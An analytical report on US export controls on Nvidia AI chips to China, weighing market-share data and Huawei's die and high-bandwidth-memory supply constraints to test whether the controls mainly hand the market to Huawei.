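# Does denying Nvidia chips to China mainly hand the market to Huawei?

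## The chips, the export controls and the dispute

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, the processors that companies use to build and run AI models. The restrictions most affect Nvidia, the American company that dominates the design of these chips. Critics argue that the restrictions mainly hand Nvidia's Chinese customers to Huawei, the leading Chinese designer. Supporters reply that Huawei cannot make enough good chips to replace Nvidia's, so China ends up with less computing power than it would have without the restrictions.

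By late 2026 the American and Chinese governments were both restricting Nvidia's chip sales to China. Washington had approved sales of one powerful chip, the H200, to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing let in only some of the chips they could have bought. It granted import licenses case by case, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, and a large stock was waiting in Hong Kong. On November 17, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China. She gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) put licensed sales at $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25.

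Kress was standing in for Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, who had resigned the week before. Huang returned as chief executive on November 23 (Combs, 2026, *Jensen Huang 'honoured to return' to Nvidia*), but there is no sign that shipments resumed. Five days later, The Star's *Jensen Huang’s return steadies Nvidia* (2026) reported no easing of the curbs on the China business or of the scrutiny in Washington. In his prepared testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) made a general case for spreading American technology and promised to comply with whatever policy the government chose, but he announced no new shipments.

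Sales from late 2026 are therefore hard to use as a test of the critics' claim. Washington had issued licenses, so a Chinese company that bought from Huawei that autumn may have done so because Beijing kept it from buying the Nvidia chip.

### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and using it means multiplying those numbers by others billions of times. An AI chip, or accelerator, does far more of these calculations at once than an ordinary computer processor can. Only a few companies can manufacture such chips (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026), and the memory they need is also scarce.

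An AI chip does its arithmetic on a die, a piece of silicon cut from a round wafer. One packaged chip may hold several dies. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips, sits beside the dies. It holds the model's numbers and feeds them to the processor quickly. A fast die with slow memory is idle much of the time, waiting for data. HBM matters for Huawei because a manufacturer that has dies but no HBM cannot finish a competitive AI chip.

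Companies use the chips for two jobs, training and inference. In training, thousands of chips build a model by processing enormous quantities of text or images and adjusting the model's numbers a little at a time. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers for users. A language model writes its answer one fragment at a time and has to read its numbers from memory again for each fragment, so memory speed often limits how fast it can answer. Training depends more on how fast the chips can do arithmetic.

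US regulators score a chip's arithmetic by "total processing performance" (TPP), roughly the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. They score its memory by bandwidth, the gigabytes it can move per second. By Nvidia's specifications, the H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The H20, which Nvidia weakened to meet US limits, has a TPP of about 2,400 and a bandwidth of 4,000. So the H20 has about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic performance but more than 80 percent of its memory speed. In *Back to the Future*, an analysis of the controls from the summer of 2025, Rhodium Group therefore judged the H20 ill suited to training large models but ideal for running them.

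A chip of that sort could still harm Washington's interests. Rhodium Group wrote that capacity for running models was arguably China's more immediate bottleneck, because the country wants to put AI into factories, logistics and most other industries. Developers also need chips for experiments. OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research, rather than for training or running its public models, according to *Don’t Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025).

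### Who makes them

Nvidia started in 1993, designing graphics chips for computer games. It turned toward AI after researchers in Toronto used its chips in 2012 for AlexNet, a program that learned to recognize objects in photographs. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so the Taiwanese company TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures the H200.

Huawei, best known abroad for phones and telecommunications equipment, designs AI chips under the name Ascend. It too depends on other companies to make them. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, produces most of Huawei's domestically made processor dies, and the memory company CXMT makes most of China's HBM. Both need specialized machinery, some of it from foreign firms such as the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

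### How the controls developed

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules and issued its first big package on October 7, 2022. The Biden administration capped the performance of the chips China could buy, intending the American lead to grow as newer chips exceeded the cap. Rhodium Group calls this approach "freeze-in-place". After the bureau tightened the rules in 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the new limits.

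The Trump administration has leaned toward what Rhodium Group calls a "sliding scale", under which Nvidia may sell better chips to China as Huawei's own improve. In April 2025 the administration stopped H20 sales through a letter to Nvidia, on the day it raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent, and in July it reversed the ban. Officials then said they had always intended the ban as leverage in negotiations, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied its removal to Chinese exports of rare earth magnets. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that Washington had accepted the argument that denying chips to China helps Huawei, though officials also made that argument.

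| Date | Measure | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | First license requirements for advanced AI chips bound for China, together with limits on chipmaking equipment | Finished chips, equipment |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits, which lead Nvidia to design the H20 | Finished chips, equipment |
| December 2024 | New limits on HBM and further limits on equipment | HBM, equipment |
| April 9, 2025 | Washington halts H20 sales | Finished chips |
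| July 14, 2025 | Nvidia announces that Washington will license the H20 after all | Finished chips |
| December 2025 | President Trump says approved Chinese customers may buy the H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government | Finished chips |
| January 14–15, 2026 | Case-by-case licensing for the H200 and similar chips, and a 25% tariff | Finished chips |
| November 16, 2026 | New rule on remote access, resale through third countries and foreign chip factories, in force from November 19 | Finished chips, foreign manufacturing |

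Under the January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), the H200 still needs an export license, but officials no longer presume that they will refuse it. They review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them. Shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export.

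The tariff came through a separate proclamation, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) summarizes. It applies to chips that enter the United States but are not intended for use there, according to the law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. Because the more lenient review applies only to exports from the United States, an H200 made in Taiwan is first shipped to the United States, where it incurs the tariff and is tested before going to China.

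The Bureau of Industry and Security published the November rule as *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It mainly targets a gap in the earlier controls, which let Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia chips rent time on them in data centers abroad. Phillips-Robins had noted reports of Chinese firms doing so in Malaysia. Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, which works out to about 760 H200s. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above that level have 90 days to obtain a license. The Bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those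 that online shops and social media companies use.

The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion to China. It makes an exception for American-owned companies. The rule also formally scraps the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in its last days and no one enforced. The Bureau does not list withdrawal of the January policy on the H200 among the changes, so the rule alone does not explain why Nvidia stopped shipping.

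Chinese developers who lost access to imported Nvidia chips could easily rent chips abroad instead of buying Huawei's Ascends. To the extent that the November rule works, it removes that option, and some of the demand should move to Chinese chips.

### Three kinds of control

People often speak of "the chip controls" as one policy. For Huawei they are at least three, and they pull in different directions.

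Controls on finished chips keep Nvidia's processors from Chinese buyers but don't restrict Huawei's production. Those buyers then look for another supplier, which raises demand for Huawei's chips. Limits on remote access work in the same way. The critics' claim applies directly only to this kind of control.

The Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on HBM in December 2024. These limit supply by leaving Huawei dependent on its stocks, on CXMT, and on whatever memory reaches it despite the rules. Controls on chipmaking equipment also limit supply, by restricting the machines SMIC and CXMT could use to expand or improve their output. Both sets of controls have had gaps. Rhodium Group found in 2025 that slow American rulemaking had given China time to stockpile HBM, and that foreign suppliers were still servicing SMIC's machines. Huawei had also used two little-known Chinese design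 firms as fronts to get dies from TSMC. The November 2026 rule addresses this last problem by giving foreign factories fewer ways to show that a chip from a designer in a restricted country falls outside the controls.

The controls on AI chips, memory and chipmaking equipment matter more in combination than individually. If Washington withholds Nvidia's chips while SMIC and CXMT can expand freely, Huawei can make more chips to meet the extra demand. If the limits on memory and equipment hold, Huawei gets more orders but can supply only about the same number of chips, and the rest of the demand goes unmet. These effects are hard to separate in the historical record because the October 2022 package restricted chips and equipment together, so Huawei's growth since then cannot simply be attributed to keeping Nvidia out.

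A person can favor selling chips to China and oppose selling it the machines that make them. Rhodium Group pointed out that a company that competes with Huawei, as Nvidia does, would want the equipment controls to stay. Phillips-Robins, who was wary of large H200 sales, thought that letting Nvidia take customers from Chinese chipmakers would work best alongside tougher limits on equipment.

### The two positions

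Supporters of sales believe that Nvidia's presence in China takes revenue and experience away from Huawei and keeps Chinese developers reliant on American technology. Lutnick said in 2025 that he wanted those developers "addicted to the American AI stack". Huang says that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

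Supporters of controls believe Huawei cannot come close to meeting Chinese demand, so most Nvidia chips sold there would add to China's computing power instead of replacing Huawei chips. They expect Beijing to keep backing Huawei whatever Washington allows. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opposes selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them.

Huang and Amodei both have money at stake. Nvidia earns revenue from every chip it sells in China, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use those chips. The mood at the December hearing favored controls in both parties. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, demands an end to any flow of advanced chips to China, and the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accuses Huang of putting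 profit ahead of national security. Their opening speeches focused on smuggling and military risk, which are reasons to withhold chips even if Huawei gains some customers.

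## What the claim says and how market share tests it

The critics' argument for selling Nvidia's chips to China rests on five premises:

1. Chinese suppliers can fill the demand that the withheld Nvidia chips would have met.
2. Chinese companies would buy from Nvidia if Washington allowed it.
3. Beijing would let them.
4. Those purchases would slow Huawei down.
5. A stronger Huawei costs the United States more than it gains from China having less computing power.

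The argument can fail at any of these premises. If Chinese suppliers can't fill the demand, the controls work as their supporters intend. If Chinese companies would rather buy from Huawei, or Beijing tells them to, an American license changes little. Huawei might also sell every chip it can make even with Nvidia in the market, so Nvidia's return wouldn't reduce its sales. Sales figures can't settle the fifth premise, which requires weighing Huawei's growth against China's total supply of computing power.

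The word "mainly" makes the claim harder to prove, because the controls could have sent Huawei many customers and still have done more to deprive China of computing power. A Chinese chip substitutes for a withheld Nvidia chip when it fills demand that the Nvidia chip would have met. A reasonable threshold for substitution is half. If Chinese chips replace more than half of the computing power that Washington withholds, the controls mainly transfer the market. Otherwise, they mainly deny China computing power. Even a high rate of substitution would not quite prove the critics right about Huawei, because other Chinese companies also make AI chips.

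### Nvidia's case to Washington

Nvidia set out its argument in a 2025 report to the US government, while lobbying to sell more chips in China. The Wire China, which reviewed the report, quotes Nvidia's prediction that without Nvidia in the market "Huawei production and sales will soar." Nvidia also warned that Huawei's chip stockpile and SMIC's growing capacity gave Huawei "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand." That December, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China.

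Nvidia collected estimates of Huawei's output from a think tank, a consultancy and several Wall Street firms rather than doing new modeling. Its forecast that Huawei would sell a million AI chips in 2025 was not far above the 812,000 that the market research firm IDC later counted in China. Nvidia's argument is weak where it draws conclusions about the market from the number of chips. It gave no timeframe for its prediction about Huawei's sales and left out the performance gap between its chips and Huawei's. Gregory Allen, an expert on chip export controls who supports them, told The Wire China that having a lot of chips is not the same as being competitive.

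Nvidia cited Reuters reporting that Huawei held a stockpile of two to three million chips made by TSMC, which the Chinese company Sophgo had illegally diverted to it. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, objected to Nvidia's use of the stockpile and asked why Huawei would have gone to TSMC if it could make that many chips itself. Huawei can sell the stockpile only once, so the stockpile is a reason to expect high sales for a while, but it is little evidence of whether Huawei can keep supplying the market afterwards. Heim thinks there are good arguments against the controls, but he complained that Nvidia had not made them.

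Huawei cannot come close to meeting world demand for AI chips. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that Huawei made 6 percent of the AI chips sold worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, and half that after adjusting for performance. Huawei's chief, Eric Xu, conceded in September 2026 that the company lacked the capacity to meet demand even in China, so he did not expect it to threaten Nvidia abroad for some time, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

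In public, Huang makes a narrower case about China alone. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that he told the Associated Press Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market and was "competing just fine" before the controls shut it out. He has also said repeatedly that American policy forces Nvidia to give up a $50 billion market to Huawei.

The reasoning behind this is more careful than the slogan. Saari (2025), in *The Rise and Fall of Nvidia’s Geopolitical Strategy*, reconstructs it as a comparison that each Chinese buyer makes. A buyer who leaves Nvidia gives up some performance and has to rewrite software built for CUDA, the layer through which programs use Nvidia's chips. A buyer who stays depends on a supplier that politics could take away. The buyer switches when

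*performance gap + cost of switching < perceived risk of dependence*

The Trump administration has leaned toward a "sliding scale" for chip sales to China. The reasoning is that selling good chips there keeps Nvidia's performance lead wide and its buyers loyal, so Chinese rivals lack the customers and capital they need to catch up. As those rivals improve, the gap closes, so Washington has to keep raising the limit on what Nvidia may sell.

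Saari thought that American politicians had upset the balance by making dependence on Nvidia look more dangerous. Members of Congress proposed mandatory location tracking for exported chips and discussed remote shut-off switches, and Lutnick talked about addicting Chinese developers. In September 2025 Beijing told companies to stop buying the H20. Xu now appeals to the same fear. He admits that Chinese chips are slower than imported ones but says their supply is guaranteed.

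Saari's inequality describes whether a buyer wants to switch, but it has no term for supply. If Huawei has sold out, a company that wants to leave Nvidia has to wait or go without.

### Estimates of Nvidia's share

Analysts agree that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen a long way, but they disagree by 20 percentage points or more about how far. The brokerage Bernstein's series appears in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Reuters saw two IDC reports. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026) gives the figures for 2025, and TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives those for the first half of 2026. Deng (2026) reported estimates from TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*.

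| Who made the estimate | Share of what | Up to 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | Nvidia's share of the AI chip market | About 95% before the controls | Zero (in May) |
| Bernstein | Nvidia's share of the AI chip market | 66% in 2024, 40% in 2025 | 8% (forecast) |
| IDC | Nvidia's share of AI chips shipped | 55% in 2025 | 34% (January to June) |
| TrendForce | All foreign suppliers' share of the AI server market | 34% in 2025 | 21% (forecast) |

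Huang's two figures make the loss look as large as possible, which is in his interest. It is also unclear whether the 95 percent refers to the period before the first controls, in October 2022, or before the H20 ban of April 2025. The earlier date fits a gradual decline to Bernstein's 66 percent in 2024, but the later one contradicts Bernstein's figure.

The independent estimates for 2025 also conflict. Bernstein gave Huawei and Nvidia shares of about 40 percent each, while IDC counted 2.2 million Nvidia chips, well over twice Huawei's 812,000. The two firms must have measured different things, but ABC News reported Bernstein's shares without a unit of measurement. Using one firm's number for one year and another's for the next can produce almost any trend.

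The gap is wider still for 2026. Huang said in May that Nvidia's share was zero, and Tom's Hardware also reports that Nvidia officially shipped no new AI chips to China in the first half of the year. ServerNews puts the H200s that Nvidia began to ship there at less than 1 percent of its data center revenue for its second fiscal quarter. Yet IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips in China between January and June. IDC did not specify which products these were, or whether they included the newer B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). The most likely explanation is that IDC counted chips that came through resellers or smugglers, or from older stock, and that Huang counted only Nvidia's own sales.

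The same difference probably explains Bernstein's forecast of 8 percent. IDC expects total shipments to grow by 19 percent in 2026, to nearly 4.8 million. Even if no more Nvidia chips had arrived after June, the 678,000 already there would be about 14 percent of that total, so Nvidia's share could not have fallen to 8 percent by IDC's count.

Xu said in September that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. He based this on data Huawei had received, and he acknowledged that Nvidia's share was hard to measure. IDC had Nvidia ahead by about 100,000 chips in June. Xu could still be right if Huawei pulled ahead over the summer or if his data leave out Nvidia chips that arrived unofficially. Bernstein expects Huawei to take about half of the market for the full year.

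### Who took the lost share

Huawei is the largest of several Chinese suppliers. Cambricon and the smaller Hygon are independent chip designers, and the internet companies Alibaba and Baidu have their own chip units, T-Head and Kunlunxin. 劉 (2026), in *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強*, gives the fullest account of IDC's count for the first half of 2026. Comparing that count with IDC's for 2025 shows roughly where Nvidia's lost share went.

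| Supplier | 2025 | January to June 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 55% | 34% | −21 |
| Huawei | 20% | 28% | +8 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | 7% | 0 |
| Cambricon | 3% | 5% | +2 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 3% | 4% | +1 |
| Hygon | 2% | 3% | +1 |
| AMD and all others | 10% | 19% | +9 |

Huawei gained about 8 of the 21 points that Nvidia lost, or just under two-fifths. Cambricon gained 2 points, a large increase for a company that started with 3. The two internet companies' chip units gained about 1 point between them. The biggest gain went to a mixed group that includes AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, and small Chinese designers such as MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX. One-point differences mean little because the table compares a full year with half a year and uses rounded shares.

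TrendForce gives internet companies a larger role. It puts the chips they design themselves at 20 percent of the Chinese AI server market in 2025 and forecasts 23 percent for 2026. It expects foreign suppliers to lose 13 points over the same period and Chinese chip suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, to gain 10. On that forecast, nearly a quarter of the share that foreign companies lose goes to internet companies' own chips, which take sales from Huawei as well as Nvidia.

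So "Huawei" in the critics' claim is partly shorthand for Chinese chipmakers in general. The difference may not matter to someone who worries that China is building an independent chip industry, but it matters more to someone who fears a single dominant rival. Huawei shares the market with Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and a dozen smaller firms, which gives it a weaker base for competing globally than it would have if it held the market alone.

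Huawei's AI chip revenue could grow by at least 60 percent in 2026, to about $12 billion, based on orders it already had, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*, which draws on the Financial Times. That is about a quarter of the $50 billion market that Huang accuses Washington of handing over. The comparison is rough because the $50 billion is Nvidia's own estimate of an opportunity, and Huawei could replace an Nvidia chip with one that sells for less.

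### How a share can reach 100 percent while most demand goes unmet

Suppose Chinese companies want 100 AI chips a year, and Nvidia sells them 95 and Huawei sells them 5. Washington then bans Nvidia's sales, and Huawei expands until it sells 30. Huawei's share of sales rises from 5 percent to 100 percent and Nvidia's falls from 95 percent to zero, much as in Huang's account. But Huawei has replaced only 25 of Nvidia's 95 chips, and Chinese companies go without the other 70. The rate of substitution is 25 divided by 95, or about 26 percent, so in this example the ban has mainly denied China computing power.

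If Huawei had expanded to 100 chips, it would have replaced all 95 of Nvidia's, and its share would still be 100 percent. Market share is a supplier's sales divided by everyone's sales, so it leaves out unmet demand. For the critics to be right in this example, Huawei would have to sell at least 53 chips, the 5 it sold before plus 48, which is just over half of Nvidia's 95.

Even 26 percent may be too high. Huawei might have grown without the ban, say from 5 chips to 15, leaving 85 for Nvidia. The ban would then account for only 15 of Huawei's chips, or about 18 percent of the 85 Nvidia chips it kept out. If instead each Huawei chip does half the work of an Nvidia chip, the 25 additional chips replace only 12 or 13 Nvidia chips, and the rate falls to about 13 percent.

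Unlike the imaginary market, the real one has not shrunk. IDC counted about two million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, and the growth rates that 劉 reports imply about 1.9 million a year earlier. Over that year Nvidia's shipments fell by roughly 530,000, while all other suppliers' rose by roughly 630,000. Huawei's rose by at most 270,000, from just over 300,000 to 572,000. Counted in chips, other suppliers more than made up for Nvidia's decline, and Huawei alone covered about half of it.

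This is the best evidence for the critics in the shipment data, and it's better than the fall in Nvidia's share. But last year's sales are a poor baseline for what Nvidia would have sold this year, since Chinese companies now want more chips. Rui Ma, the founder of Tech Buzz China, told the Associated Press in June that demand for AI chips in China still exceeded supply. Xu's admission about Huawei's capacity also suggests a shortage, and it is hard to explain as salesmanship. Nvidia could therefore presumably have sold many more chips than it did the year before. A count of the chips the restrictions withheld should include those extra sales, but nobody knows how many there would have been.

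The chips also differ in computing power, but IDC's published market shares count them equally. The 630,000 additional chips would match the total computing power of the lost Nvidia chips only if each averaged about 85 percent as much. Whether they do depends heavily on which Nvidia chip they replaced. The H20 is so much weaker at arithmetic than the H200 that a Chinese chip can replace it in many tasks and still fall well short of an H200.

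IDC also breaks down shipments by type of chip. Shipments of graphics processing units (GPUs), the general-purpose design that Nvidia sells and developers most often use for training, fell by 26 percent to 991,000. Shipments of other AI chips, which designers often tailor to narrower tasks such as inference, rose by almost 80 percent to 1,016,000 and passed GPUs for the first time. Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon supplied 95 percent of these other chips. Some of the new supply may therefore have replaced Nvidia chips less well for training than for inference.

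### What the share figures leave out

Market share also doesn't show why a buyer changed supplier. The critics' claim is about the effect of American policy, but Beijing has also been pushing buyers toward Chinese chips. According to Khaleej Times, the Chinese central government started a new wave of spending on AI infrastructure in 2025, and many of the local computing centers that followed came with implicit instructions to buy Chinese. ABC News reports that by the time Huang had won permission to sell the H200, Beijing had turned to encouraging Chinese designs. TrendForce attributes much of the expected growth of Chinese suppliers in 2026 to that encouragement, and by August it was forecasting that they would take 90 percent of the domestic market. Chinese companies would therefore have gained some of Nvidia's lost share even if Washington had withheld no chips.

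Earlier American measures also make market share harder to interpret. Washington began cutting Huawei off from advanced chips and chipmaking machinery in 2019, three years before it restricted Nvidia's sales to China as a whole. By 2022, Huawei and its Chinese peers had already started developing domestic replacements.

Figures based on a company's reported sales, such as Huang's zero, usually leave out smuggled chips. Someone who reads the zero as a measure of the Nvidia hardware reaching China will think the controls are tighter than they are. IDC's 34 percent may include some smuggled chips, which would make it a better measure of what Chinese companies are using but a worse measure of how much business Nvidia has kept.

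Neither kind of count includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. An Nvidia chip in a Malaysian data center counts as a sale in Malaysia, even if a Chinese company uses it full-time. Until the November 2026 rule, leaving out these rentals could overstate both how much computing power the controls denied China and how much they helped Huawei.

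## How many Ascend chips Huawei can make

The critics' first premise is that Chinese suppliers, of which Huawei is the largest, can fill the demand Nvidia leaves behind. Huawei has mostly kept its production figures secret, so analysts estimate its output from the supply of the parts in each chip. The scarcest part, which limits the total, was at first the processor die and has been high-bandwidth memory since about 2025.

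### From wafer to finished chip

A chip factory prints the same die many times on a wafer 300 millimeters across. It tests the dies and throws away the bad ones. A packaging line then mounts the good dies beside their memory, and some of the finished packages fail too. The number of chips that the supply of dies allows is therefore

*wafers × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per chip × packaging yield*

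and the number that the supply of memory allows is

*memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip × packaging yield*

Huawei's output can't exceed the smaller of the two.

Die yield depends heavily on size, because a large die is more likely than a small one to have a defect somewhere on it. If defects fall at random across the wafer, the share of dies that escape them is

*Y* = exp(−*D* × *A*)

where *D* is the number of defects per square centimeter and *A* is the area of the die in square centimeters.

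Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimeters each. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's 2026 chip, the 950, also has two dies, but Huawei shrank them to about 400 square millimeters each, probably to improve the yield. SMIC does not publish its defect density, so the table below uses two possible values. The lower one, 0.14 defects per square centimeter, gives the 910C's dies a yield close to the 40 percent that the press reported in early 2025. The higher one, 0.26, follows from Epoch AI's illustrative assumption that 70 percent of Huawei's small phone processors work.

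| | 910C | 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | about 80 | about 143 |
| Die yield at 0.14 defects per cm² | 39% | 57% |
| Two-die chips per wafer, before packaging losses | 16 | 41 |
| Die yield at 0.26 defects per cm² | 18% | 35% |
| Two-die chips per wafer, before packaging losses | 7 | 25 |

At the lower defect density, each wafer produces about two and a half times as many 950s as 910Cs. Most of that gain comes from fitting more dies on the wafer, and the rest comes from the better yield. The 950's smaller die is a bigger advantage when the defect density is higher.

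The comparison somewhat overstates the 950's advantage because it assumes that SMIC makes both chips equally well. SMIC makes the 950's dies on a newer process, N+3. Ahmad and Wagner took apart a Huawei phone processor made on N+3 for *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (2026). They found that the process packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's older N6 but needs more printing steps, costs more and is less mature. TrendForce considered SMIC's previous process, N+2, the most stable and highest-yielding in China. Still, the 950 would lose its whole advantage only if N+3 had about 2.7 times as many defects per square centimeter as N+2.

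A shortage of HBM can limit Huawei's output no matter how many dies SMIC makes. If SMIC processes 1,000 wafers of 910C dies at the lower defect density, Huawei gets about 32,000 good dies, enough to start 16,000 chips. At the 80 percent packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes, roughly 13,000 of those chips work. But each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, so starting 16,000 chips takes 128,000 stacks. If Huawei has only 80,000, it can start 10,000 chips and finish 8,000. The other 12,000 good dies go into storage, and more wafers from SMIC would add to that stock without increasing the number of finished chips.

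### What outsiders know about SMIC's yield

The best-known yield figure comes from a Financial Times report of February 2025. According to TrendForce's summary, Huawei had raised the yield on its latest AI chips to nearly 40 percent, from 20 percent a year earlier, and its Ascend line was profitable for the first time. Tsai and Li write in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* that the newspaper relied on unnamed industry sources, who said Huawei was aiming for 60 percent. It is unclear whether the 40 percent refers to dies or to finished chips. If it refers to finished chips and a fifth of them fail in packaging, the die yield is about 50 percent.

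Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* takes Morgan Stanley's estimate from a snippet of the bank's report posted on social media. The snippet gives a yield of 30 percent in 2025 and a forecast of 70 percent by 2027, with SMIC's output of AI wafers growing from 7,000 to 18,000 a month. It also gives SMIC's 2025 revenue from the chips as 58.5 million renminbi, at a price of 50,000 renminbi per 910B. That would be fewer than 1,200 chips in a year, so "million" is almost certainly a mistake for "billion".

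The other evidence on SMIC's yields is weaker. Tom's Hardware reported that only about one in five of the dies SMIC makes for Cambricon meets its targets, though a die that fails may still work in a slower product. A post on the SemiWiki forum relays a Korean press forecast, made before SMIC had started full production, of a yield of about 30 percent from its 5-nanometer process. These figures put the yield between 20 and 50 percent in 2025, which is too wide a range to support an estimate of Huawei's output on its own. They also don't cover the N+3 process, which SMIC uses to make the 950.

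### Dies from TSMC and memory from Korea

Huawei relied largely on foreign parts in 2024 and 2025. It bought about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that these wafers gave Huawei more than 2.9 million Ascend dies.

At two dies per chip, the TSMC dies would make at most 1.45 million 910Cs. The stockpile of two to three million AI chips that Nvidia described to Washington was probably these same dies, with each die counted as a chip, which makes the stockpile sound up to twice as large as it was. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use up the dies by about the middle of 2026.

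They thought SMIC could take over by then. They put its capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, growing to 60,000 a year later and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei has also been equipping its own factories. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. At the yields in the table above, that would take 5,500 to 11,000 wafers a month if none of the dies came from TSMC. SMIC therefore appears to have enough capacity, though it also has to make Huawei's phone processors and Cambricon's AI chips on its advanced lines, and only some of those lines run N+3.

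Huawei depended on a rush of imports for its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Bureau of Industry and Security announced its HBM controls on December 2, 2024, and gave companies until December 31 to comply. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China between those dates. Including earlier shipments and those from other suppliers, China had 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs.

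Epoch AI used these figures to estimate what was left at the start of 2026:

1. Huawei received 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. In late 2024 and 2025 it made about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight each. Those chips contain about 6.1 million stacks.
3. One package in five failed, so Huawei used about 7.6 million stacks to make them.
4. That left 2.8 million stacks, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after packaging losses.

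Epoch AI then added 150,000 chips because it thinks smuggled memory left part of the stockpile unused in 2025, bringing the total to 430,000 910Cs for 2026. This total depends heavily on Epoch AI's assumption that Huawei received 80 percent of the imports. If Huawei had received 70 percent, the same calculation would leave it enough memory for only 150,000 chips, before counting the smuggled memory.

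### Why CXMT makes so little HBM

CXMT is a large manufacturer of ordinary memory. Wang, Xie and Patel estimated in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (2026) that it could process about 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, but used only about 5,000 of those for HBM.

HBM is hard to make because it requires stacking eight or more thin memory dies. The dies can crack or warp during stacking, and one bad joint can ruin the whole stack. Wang and colleagues estimate that 35 percent of CXMT's dies for HBM3, a generation of HBM from 2022, pass testing, and that 70 percent of the stacks survive assembly. Together, these rates give an overall yield of about 25 percent.

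CXMT also has little financial reason to make HBM. A worldwide memory shortage has made its ordinary products very profitable, with an operating margin of about 70 percent in the first quarter of 2026. A wafer of ordinary memory also gives it more than three times as much capacity to sell as a wafer of HBM. In the prospectus it filed to sell shares to the public, CXMT set aside no money specifically for HBM. Wang and colleagues nevertheless expect CXMT to use about 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026, because they think Beijing will push it to.

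Other reports had the company moving faster. Digital Today reported a plan for 60,000 wafers a month, with mass production of HBM3 by the end of 2026. In January, though, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) said that technical barriers and pressure to use Chinese equipment were delaying mass production. The delay seems to have lasted until at least November 25, when Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it.

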